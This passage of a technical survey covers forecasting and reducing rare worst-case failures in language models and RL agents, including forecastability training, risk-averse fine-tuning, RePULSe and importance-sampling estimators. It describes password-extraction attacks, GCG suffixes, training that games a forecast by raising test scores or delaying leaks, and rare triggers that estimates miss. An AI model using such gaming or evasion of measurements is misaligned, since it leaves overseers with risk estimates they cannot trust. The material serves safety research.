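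The *rank term* is noise from the positions of the ten highest scores, and it usually makes the forecast too high. The method assigns the i-th highest of m scores a share of i/(m+1), which is correct on average. But the line uses the logarithm of that share, which can still be wrong on average. With 1,000 test prompts and an exponential tail in which scores rise by 1 each time the share of prompts above them falls by a factor of e, the highest score averages 0.58 above its assigned place, and the tenth highest only 0.05 above. The line therefore rises too steeply, and the error grows as we extend it.

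With ten scores and a deployment ten times the size of the test, the rank term averages about 0.8 times the rise per factor of e. In the worked example, this would turn a worst-prompt probability of 23% into a forecast of 37%. This error probably explains part of the overestimation that Jones and colleagues found, which grew with the length of the forecast. Assigning slightly different places to the scores can remove the average error but not the random variation around it.

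The *curvature term* appears when the tail isn't straight. The line's forecast is too high if scores rise more and more slowly as prompts become rarer, and too low if they rise faster and faster.

The *occupancy term* appears when the deployment contains a dangerous kind of prompt that the test lacks. Suppose one prompt in 5,000 is of this kind. A test of 1,000 prompts has an 82% chance of containing none, but a deployment of 100,000 contains about 20. If the ordinary prompts follow a line with slope −2 and intercept −14, a test with only ordinary prompts gives a forecast of about 3% for the worst-prompt probability. If the rare prompts cause the failure 90% of the time, the true probability is about 30 times the forecast.

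The tests that do include such a prompt don't give a good forecast either. One score of 2.25 (a p of 90%) among nine ordinary scores makes the line so steep that the forecast for 100,000 prompts is nearly 100%. Two developers who test the same model with 1,000 prompts each could therefore get forecasts of 3% and nearly 100%, and neither would see a reason to doubt the result.

### What happens with real conversations

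In the misuse tests of Jones and colleagues, a single model wrote all the prompts for each substance, mostly from the same instruction, so they were less varied than prompts from real users. A sample of 1,000 probably included most kinds of prompt in the full set, and the tests therefore provided little evidence about the occupancy term.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They derived the risk score from the probability that a model begins its response with an offensive word. They tested eleven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and the forecast for the worst prompt was too low for every one.

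The error can be large even when the forecast covers only about eight times as many prompts as the sample. In one example, a forecast from 250 prompts of the worst of 2,050 was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. This example was chosen for its large error, so it isn't typical.

A separate analysis of WildChat used 5,000 test prompts, 50,000 deployment prompts, and several scores besides the offensive-word score. The table gives the average error as a multiple of the rise in score per factor of e. The rank term alone would produce a multiple of 0.79.

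| Score | Average forecast error |
|---|---|
| Toxicity, according to a classifier | +2.46 |
| Length of the response | +1.85 |
| Average improbability per token of the response | +0.83 |
| Probability of an offensive first word | +0.35 |
| Total improbability of the response | −0.66 |

Most of these forecasts were too high. Schwarzer and Niekum's explanation is that some scores have a ceiling. A classifier's toxicity score can't exceed 1, for example, so scores flatten out near the top while the line keeps rising. The offensive-word forecast, which was too low with smaller sets of prompts, was slightly too high here. A developer therefore can't use a result for one score and sample size to predict which way the forecast will err for another.

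Collecting more data did not reliably fix the problem. When the test size varied from 1,000 to 25,000, with the deployment always ten times as large, the error approached the rank term's value for only one score, the average improbability per token. Fitting the line to 500 scores instead of ten didn't consistently help either. It made the forecast of response length too low, with an error of −1.51, and raised the error for average improbability from +1.13 to +6.65 (measured with a slightly different way of drawing the samples).

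### Training a model to have a predictable tail

Since no forecasting formula can make up for a kind of prompt that the test lacks, Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead. Ordinary safety training may not be enough, because lowering every score by the same factor leaves the tail's shape unchanged. Their training works as follows:

1. Take a large set of prompts and split it at random into a small test set and a large deployment set.
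2. Fit the line to the highest test scores.
3. Compare the line with the highest deployment scores. The j-th highest of N scores shows what to expect from the worst of N/j prompts, so one deployment set provides checks at many sizes.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the squared errors, then repeat with a new split.

The sum of these errors is the *forecastability loss*:

Σ w_j (forecast for rank j − actual score at rank j)².

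The sum covers only ranks beyond those of the test scores. The weights w_j make each tenfold increase in deployment size count equally. Both the line and the actual scores depend on the model's parameters, so training can change either.

This freedom is dangerous because training can correct a forecast that is too low by raising the test scores until the line is high enough, instead of lowering the worst deployment scores. In one language-model experiment without any protection, training made the forecast more accurate by making the model worse. The average squared error on new prompts fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest probability of a failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

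The remedy is an *improving-only mask*, which passes the gradient for a prompt's score only if following it would lower that score. If the forecast is too low for a deployment prompt, the mask lets training lower that prompt's score but blocks the gradients that would raise the test scores to match it. The mask can't guarantee that every prompt becomes safer, because all prompts share the same parameters and an update meant for one can raise the score of another.

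In the main language-model experiment, a system prompt gave the model a one-word password and told it never to reveal the word. Each user prompt was an attempt to extract the password, and p is the probability that the model's next token is the password. About 0.3% of the prompts were much stronger attacks that the researchers had optimized against the model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The researchers trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, on 33 passwords and evaluated it on seven others.

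In the other test, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, and about 0.15% of the layouts contain many traps. The risk score is *regret*, the best possible return minus the agent's return. The table shows the factor by which each method reduced the squared forecast error. Direct training lowers the risk scores (or, on the grid, maximizes the return) without accounting for the forecast. Calibration corrects the forecast with a fitted linear formula and can be combined with either kind of training.

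| Method | Password | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration alone | below 6 | 6 |
| Direct training | below 6 | 15 |
| Direct training and calibration | below 6 | 26 |
| Forecastability training | about 60 | 14 |
| Forecastability training and calibration | about 75 | 52 |

The models also became safer. Forecastability training and direct training both lowered the highest probability of leaking a new password by about 40 orders of magnitude. On the grid, forecastability training cut the worst regret by a factor of 3.5 and raised the average return by 27%, while direct training cut the worst regret by a factor of 2.6 and raised the average return by 18%.

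The grid results are weaker evidence for the new loss, because direct training improved the raw forecast just as much and the new loss did better only after calibration.

### Whether the model becomes safer or only fits the forecast

A developer who trains a model against a measurement has to check that it still means the same thing afterward. The password score depends only on the first token of the reply, so a model could lower it by revealing the password a few words later. Schwarzer and Niekum tested for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each version of a four-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies, including 170 where it appeared only after the first token, while the trained model leaked it in none. Even if all the replies were independent, this would only limit the trained model's leak rate to about one in 2,700, but it is good evidence that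 training had not moved the leaks to later in the reply.

Forecasts from five methods that training never used also improved, by factors of 153 to 632, which suggests that training did not just fit one particular forecasting formula. The five methods included lines through different numbers of scores and a generalized Pareto fit.

Much of the improvement with the mask came from compressing the scores rather than straightening the tail. Pushing all the scores down can also bring them closer together, which makes any forecast more accurate because there is less variation to predict. In a harder version of the password game, the mask reduced the squared error by a factor of 185, but when the researchers rescaled the trained scores to roughly their original spread, the error was five times larger than before training. They treat the rescaled figure as a diagnostic because there is no single correct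 way to discount compression. The lower risk is real, but the result doesn't show that the tail's shape became easier to forecast.

The *minimal-change* version limits this effect. It lets a score return to its original value if training has lowered it, penalizes any rise above that value, and keeps the spread of the highest scores close to that of a straightened copy of the original tail. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the harder password game and 3.2 on toxic WildChat prompts. After rescaling, the factors were 3.5 and 3.2, so most of this smaller improvement came from the tail's shape.

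The gain in safety was smaller too. The highest probability of leaking a password fell by 2.6 orders of magnitude, compared with 44.5 for the masked version. On WildChat, the forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts, but every set contained at least one prompt that became riskier, by up to a factor of ten. A developer may still prefer the minimal-change version because it changes the model's other behavior much less. In the first training runs on WildChat, where the penalty for changing the model acted on the wrong token, both the masked version and direct training ruined the model's replies. The minimal-change models, trained with the penalty on the correct token, still answered normally.

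It is harder to know what happens with kinds of failure that are also absent from the training prompts. Training can lower the scores of rare attacks only if the large deployment sets contain them, and Schwarzer and Niekum tested the models on new prompts of the same kinds as in training. Because training requires scores for deployment-sized sets, they suggest the method for developers who need many forecasts from small tests.

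The password training used about 31,000 prompts. If a dangerous kind of prompt made up one in a million, a random set of that size would have about a 3% chance of containing one, while a deployment of ten million prompts would contain about ten. Both the loss and the later checks would most likely miss it. The forecast for the worst prompt would then be too low, even if the known prompts lay on a nearly perfect line.

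## Training policies and language models against their worst outcomes

Schwarzer and Niekum train a model so that its worst outcomes become easier to forecast. Most other methods lower the tail mean directly, and researchers tried them first on simulated agents and later on language models. The work on simulated agents exposed a problem that larger batches don't solve.

### A tail without successes

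*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) examines the standard method, which computes its gradient from the worst fraction α of each batch. With 400 runs per step and α = 0.05, the method uses the worst 20 runs and discards the other 380. If those 20 runs are all equally bad, the gradient is zero.

This happened in a maze with a short path and a long path to the goal. The agent loses one point per step, up to 32, and earns 16 for reaching the goal. In 20% of runs, a guard on the short path charges a random fee that averages 32 points. The short path therefore has the better average, while the long path has the better tail mean at α = 0.05. During standard tail training, the agent took the long path in up to half of its runs, but none of these runs ranked among the worst 5%. In most training steps, none of the worst runs reached the guard or the goal, and all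 had the same loss of 32. The estimated quantile q was also 32, so X − q, the factor that multiplies each run's gradient, was zero for every run in the tail.

Greenberg and colleagues call this *blindness to success*. They prove that if a share β of runs ties for the worst loss, and β is above α, the chance of escaping within n steps is at most

n e^(−2N(β−α)²),

where N is the batch size. For β = 0.25, α = 0.05 and N = 400, this is below one in ten million even over a million steps. The bound falls as N grows, because the true tail mean is flat at such a policy and only sampling noise can move training off it.

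The method combines two remedies. The first starts with the ordinary average (a tail fraction of 1) and lowers the fraction steadily to its target over the first 80% of training. For a target of 0.05, training uses the worst 41% of runs at the halfway point. The second oversamples difficult conditions, such as a high probability that the guard is present. The cross-entropy method adjusts the distribution of conditions at every step, and importance weights correct for the change. Of the 400 runs in a batch, 320 come from this harder distribution and 80 from the original one.

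In the maze, the agent needed both. With the gradual schedule alone it learned the short path, and with oversampling alone it stayed blind to the long one. The three tasks turned out as follows:

| Task | Training on the average | Standard tail training | Both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, α = 0.05 | Short path, with large losses when the guard charges | Never learns the long path | Long path |
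| Following an erratic driver, α = 0.01 | Rare collisions | Worse tail mean than training on the average | No collisions; tail cost 28% below the other methods |
| Allocating servers | Four by default; slow at peak loads | Eight at all times | Five by default, more at peaks; better tail mean than standard tail training and a smaller loss in the average |

At α = 0.01, the method estimates the tail's threshold from only the 80 runs in each batch of 400 that use the original conditions. These 80 contain 0.8 tail runs on average, whereas the full batch would contain four even without oversampling. The threshold is roughly the worst loss among the 80, so it varies widely between steps. In 90% of steps, the true share of runs beyond this threshold lies between 0.06% and 3.7%, so the agent often trains on a much larger or smaller tail than the stated 1%.

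The importance weights are also inexact, because the researchers limit them to between 1/5 and 5 for stability. If the sampler makes a condition 50 times as common, its weight should be 1/50. The limit raises that to 1/5, so the condition counts ten times as much as it should. This makes the agent more cautious than the stated objective requires.

### Tail-mean fine-tuning from human feedback

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a reward model on people's preferences, then trains a language model to raise the average reward, with a penalty that keeps the model close to its original version. Chaudhary and co-authors replaced the average with a tail mean in *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025). They tested the method on three text-generation tasks with GPT-2 and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. They report that the resulting models handled toxic and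 negative prompts more cautiously and did better than ordinary RLHF over all prompts.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines this objective as the tail mean of the outputs to each prompt, averaged over prompts, which differs from the tail mean over all traffic. The two models from the first section both fail once in 10,000 uses. With α = 0.001, both have a tail mean of 0.1 over all traffic. The per-prompt version is also 0.1 if every prompt carries the same small risk. If a single prompt causes all the failures, its tail mean is 1 and every other prompt's is 0, so the average is only 0.0001. The per-prompt objective therefore gives very little weight to a rare prompt that always fails.

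It also requires many outputs per prompt. To get one tail output on average, a developer has to sample 10 outputs from the same prompt at α = 0.1 and 1,000 at α = 0.001.

Liu and colleagues train one model that takes α as an input, so a user can choose the degree of caution later. A small network predicts the tail threshold for each prompt and α. Like the trained threshold that Levy and colleagues tested, the predicted threshold does not have to be fitted to each batch, but the gradient is still noisy when α is small. The bound on the squared error of the threshold's gradient is proportional to 1/α², so reducing α from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies the bound by 10,000.

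They trained with α at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and tested at values in between. The table shows tail means for Pythia-70M, a very small model, over the worst 20% and the worst 80% of outputs. Lower is better throughout, and the rows for a single α use the method of Chaudhary and co-authors:

| Training | Harm score | Toxicity | Chance that a review isn't positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.83; 2.38 | 0.460; 0.400 | 0.48; 0.43 |
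| α = 0.9 | −5.57; −8.74 | 0.292; 0.094 | 0.71; 0.11 |
| α = 0.1 | −8.48; −9.14 | 0.105; 0.086 | 0.34; 0.21 |
| One model for every α | −8.54; −9.19 | 0.105; 0.083 | 0.33; 0.10 |

Training on the worst tenth improved the worst fifth of outputs on every task. For harm and toxicity, it also did slightly better than the α = 0.9 model over the worst 80%, so caution seems to have had little downside there. It did worse on movie reviews, where the figure for the worst 80% rose from 0.11 to 0.21, but those results had a standard deviation of about 0.25 across five training runs, so the difference could be noise.

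The scores come from the same kind of automated model that guided training. As a separate check, the researchers had Gemma 4 31B judge the answers. It rated the adjustable model about equal to models each trained for a single α, which won between 49% and 56% of comparisons.

These experiments cover common bad outputs. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 outputs makes up one-thousandth of the worst tenth. Training at α = 0.1 gives it ten times its ordinary weight, but this doesn't help in the many batches that contain no such failure.

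### RiskPO and bundled questions

Training on the worst outcomes is hard with a yes-or-no reward, which can rank answers only as right or wrong. *RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains models on math questions and gets around this by scoring answers in bundles. It draws ten answers to each question and forms bundles with one answer from each of five questions, so a bundle has between zero and five right answers. Bundles in the worst fifth get a weight of 1.5, the middle three-fifths a weight of 1, and the best fifth a weight of 0.

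This tail is well sampled. If the batch size of 512 refers to questions, each step has about 1,024 bundles, and about 205 of them fall in the worst fifth. If it refers to answers, the worst fifth contains about 20 bundles. But the tail isn't rare. For a model that gets half its answers right, the worst fifth consists roughly of bundles with at most one right answer.

RiskPO averaged 46.7% on six difficult math benchmarks, compared with 40.4% for GRPO, a common method that maximizes the average reward, and 43.9% for DAPO, an improved version of GRPO. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 questions each, and three more correct answers across those two account for 60% of the lead over DAPO. During training, RiskPO's average reward was almost the same as GRPO's, but the lower tail of its rewards was clearly better.

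The comparison of bundle sizes is more relevant to rare failures. On two easier benchmarks, RiskPO scored 68.3% on average with bundles of five and 65.8% without bundling, while GRPO scored 66.6%. The tail objective therefore did worse than the ordinary average-reward objective when it had only yes-or-no rewards.

Bundling wouldn't help with a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers. About 99.95% of bundles would be perfect, so even the worst fifth would consist almost entirely of perfect bundles. With 5,120 answers per batch, a failure would appear about once every two steps.

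Better benchmark scores are also weak evidence that training improves the worst outcomes. In *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) improved math results with an objective that favors the best outcomes. This objective and the one that targets the worst outcomes both put more weight on hard questions, which may explain why each can raise scores.

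### Finding bad outputs with a learned proposal

Ordinary training lowers the probability of a bad output directly only when the model happens to produce it. As training succeeds, this happens less often and progress slows. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, add a proposal to the training loop to keep finding bad outputs. Their method, RePULSe, repeats these steps:

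1. Draw outputs from the current model and make an ordinary update that raises the average reward.
2. Draw more outputs from the proposal, a second language model.
3. Weight each of these by its probability under a target distribution divided by its probability under the proposal, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
4. Lower the main model's log-probability of these outputs in proportion to their weights.
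5. Train the proposal to match the target for the updated model.

As in Dorman and colleagues' method, the target is the current model's distribution tilted by e^(bL), where L is the loss (here the negative reward) and b is the strength of the tilt.

Step 4 has a precise meaning. Differentiating the logarithm of the average of e^(bL) gives

∇ log E[e^(bL)] = E_target[∇ log P(x; θ)],

so lowering the log-probability of outputs from the target also lowers this average, which large losses dominate. If the target contains only failures, in proportion to their probability under the model, the same calculation gives

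∇ log p = E[∇ log P(x; θ) | x is a failure].

The second loss then minimizes the logarithm of the failure probability p. Because ∇ log p is ∇p divided by p, this gradient doesn't fade just because p is small, but estimating it requires examples of failures.

Zhao and colleagues briefly tried the failures-only target and found that it worked worse. They suggest this is partly because the proposal gets no signal when none of its draws is bad enough to count as a failure. The tilted target always gives more weight to worse outputs, so it can guide the proposal before any failure appears.

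### What RePULSe achieved

In a small experiment, DistilGPT2 completed the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and an output failed if it contained a word from a list of mostly swear words. There were few enough possible outputs to calculate the failure probability exactly. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered this probability quickly and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept lowering it and reached a far lower failure probability, with almost the same average reward.

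The larger experiments used SmolLM-135M with outputs of up to 20 tokens and Llama-3.2-1B with outputs of up to 100. Both models trained on 20,000 prompts, some adversarial, and an output counted as bad if its reward fell below a strict threshold. Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same total number of samples. RePULSe used about half of its samples for the proposal, so it made half as many updates to the main model. It still gave a better combination of average return and bad-output rate than the alternatives, at least where bad outputs were already uncommon. One of those alternatives used the same second loss but drew its samples from the main model, so the learned proposal contributed to the gain.

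The evaluations used 10,000 held-out prompts for the smaller model and 2,500 for the larger one, which is too few to confirm very low rates. Even if none of the outputs were bad, the upper limit on the rate for new prompts would be about one in 3,300 for the smaller model and one in 830 for the larger one.

The researchers also attacked the models with GCG, a method that uses gradients to find a suffix that makes a harmful answer more likely. They drew 1,000 outputs for each attacked prompt and counted the attack as successful if any output was bad. This criterion is strict, since an attack that produces a bad output once in 1,000 tries on average would count as successful 63% of the time. RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate, but the test had only ten hand-picked prompts.

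RePULSe's advantage also depends on how close the main model is to the end of its training. With a weaker penalty for departing from the original model, training took longer to converge. RePULSe still did better than other methods after the same number of passes through the data, but much worse after the same number of samples. Zhao and colleagues expect it to overtake them with more computation, though they haven't shown this for slower training on realistic prompts.

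### Minimizing an estimated failure probability

RePULSe varies the outputs to a given set of prompts. Wu and Hilton, who consider searching for inputs, argue more generally that any estimate of a failure probability can serve as a training objective if it is differentiable in the model's parameters, and that adversarial training is one case of this.

To see this, draw prompts x₁, …, x_n from a proposal that favors dangerous prompts, and let r(x; θ) be the elicitation probability of prompt x. The importance sampling estimate of the failure probability is

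(1/n) Σ w(x_i) r(x_i; θ),

where w(x) is the importance weight. The weights depend on the two prompt distributions but not on the model, so the gradient is

(1/n) Σ w(x_i) ∇r(x_i; θ).

Minimizing the estimate is therefore a form of adversarial training. It means finding prompts that cause failures and training the model not to fail on them, with more weight on prompts that are likely to come up in use. As with other adversarial training, if the search finds no failing prompt, the estimate is zero or close to it, and there is nothing useful to minimize.

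Activation extrapolation could still give a training signal when no failing input is available, because it doesn't need one. But Wu and Hilton tested only the estimates and did not train a model to lower them.

### Training toward the blind spot

An estimator that misses some failures causes more trouble in training than in a single measurement. Take the two-sided example again, in which a normal variable fails above 4 or below −4 and a proposal centered at 4 misses the lower failures. If training can change the variable's mean θ, the best choice is 0, but moving θ down lowers the estimate:

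| θ | Estimated failure probability | True failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2×10⁻⁵ | 6.3×10⁻⁵ |
| −1 | 2.9×10⁻⁷ | 0.00135 |
| −2 | 9.9×10⁻¹⁰ | 0.023 |

When θ reaches −1, the estimate has fallen by a factor of 110, while the true rate has risen by a factor of 21. Recomputing the importance weights for each new θ doesn't help, because reweighting can't add failures that were never sampled.

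Activation extrapolation can fail in a similar way. In the earlier example, the gap between the target token's score and the best other score has a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 2, so a normal fit gives a failure probability of 2.9×10⁻⁷. Suppose that one input in a million also contains a trigger that always causes the failure. The trigger is too rare to noticeably affect the fitted mean or standard deviation. If training reduces the standard deviation on ordinary inputs to 1.5, the estimate falls to 1.3×10⁻¹¹, but the true failure rate is still at least one in a million. Refitting after every step doesn't prevent this, because each new fit describes ordinary inputs correctly but still misses the trigger.

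### When the proposal goes out of date

A nearly perfect proposal can also become poor because training succeeds. Suppose a model produces one kind of failure once in 1,000 outputs and a second kind once in 100,000. The ideal proposal draws the first kind 99% of the time and the second 1% of the time. Training then reduces the first kind to one in ten million outputs but leaves the second unchanged. The second kind now makes up almost all remaining failures, but the old proposal still draws it only 1% of the time.

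With 100 draws from the old proposal, there is a 37% chance that none is of this kind. The estimate is then about 10⁻⁷, a hundredth of the true rate. If the weights within each kind are equal, all 100 weights are the same and the effective sample size is 100, the maximum. A developer would see a large improvement and no warning that the estimate is too low.

Retuning can correct this if at least one draw comes from the neglected kind, because that draw's weight is now 10,000 times as large as the others. Zhao and colleagues retrain their proposal throughout for this reason. They also choose a training objective that penalizes the proposal for missing parts of the target, rather than one that lets it settle on a single kind of bad output. In limited tests, a target based on the original model worked worse than one based on the current model.

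Greenberg and colleagues address the same problem with the 80 runs per step drawn from the original conditions. These runs can show that the dangerous conditions have changed. In the maze, the sampler first raised the guard's fees, then gradually returned to the original distribution once the agent had learned to avoid the guard. But 80 runs per step are too few for much rarer failures. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs would have an 18% chance of appearing at all in the 20,000 original-condition runs drawn over 250 steps.

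Even a current proposal may produce few failures. Suppose the tilt makes each failure 10,000 times as likely relative to a harmless output. Failures then make up about 91% of the target if the model's failure rate is one in 1,000, but only 1% if it is one in a million, so at the lower rate even a proposal that matches the target perfectly would rarely produce them. Zhao and colleagues note that their proposal generally produces fewer bad outputs as the main model improves, and they expect learning to be harder for models that rarely fail to begin with. A stronger tilt would produce more failures, but it would also make the importance weights more uneven whenever the proposal doesn't match the target.

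An outdated learned tail threshold is less dangerous because it makes the model look worse than it is. On average, Rockafellar and Uryasev's expression is never below the true tail mean, whatever the threshold. But an outdated threshold does slow training. If training halves the scale of exponential losses, the share above the old threshold for α = 0.001 falls from one in 1,000 to one in a million, and almost no samples contribute to the gradient until the threshold adjusts.

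### What each correction needs during training

The methods differ in what a developer must know or keep updating while the model changes:

| Method | Probabilities needed | Score needed | What must follow the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail mean of plain batches | None beyond the model's own | Graded, to rank outcomes within the tail | The batch quantile, which each new batch supplies |
| Learned threshold | None beyond the model's own | Graded | The threshold |
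| Oversampled conditions | Those of the conditions, original and altered | Graded | The sampler |
| RePULSe | Those of outputs, under model and proposal | Graded | The proposal |
| Extreme value fit | None for the fit itself | Graded, with a smooth tail | The threshold and the fitted tail |
| Activation extrapolation | None, but access to activations | A failure that the activations determine | The fitted distribution |

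A developer can reweight RePULSe's outputs exactly, but they have no formula for reweighting prompts that someone wrote to be dangerous. RePULSe works with any set of prompts, so the developer has to choose them. As with forecastability training, a failure that none of these prompts can trigger becomes rarer only if the training happens to generalize to it.

Splitting has no proposal distribution that training could make outdated, but it needs a score that rises before a failure. Training could change how the score relates to failure. For example, if a model learns to write harmless openings before harmful answers, a score based on openings will no longer predict failures.
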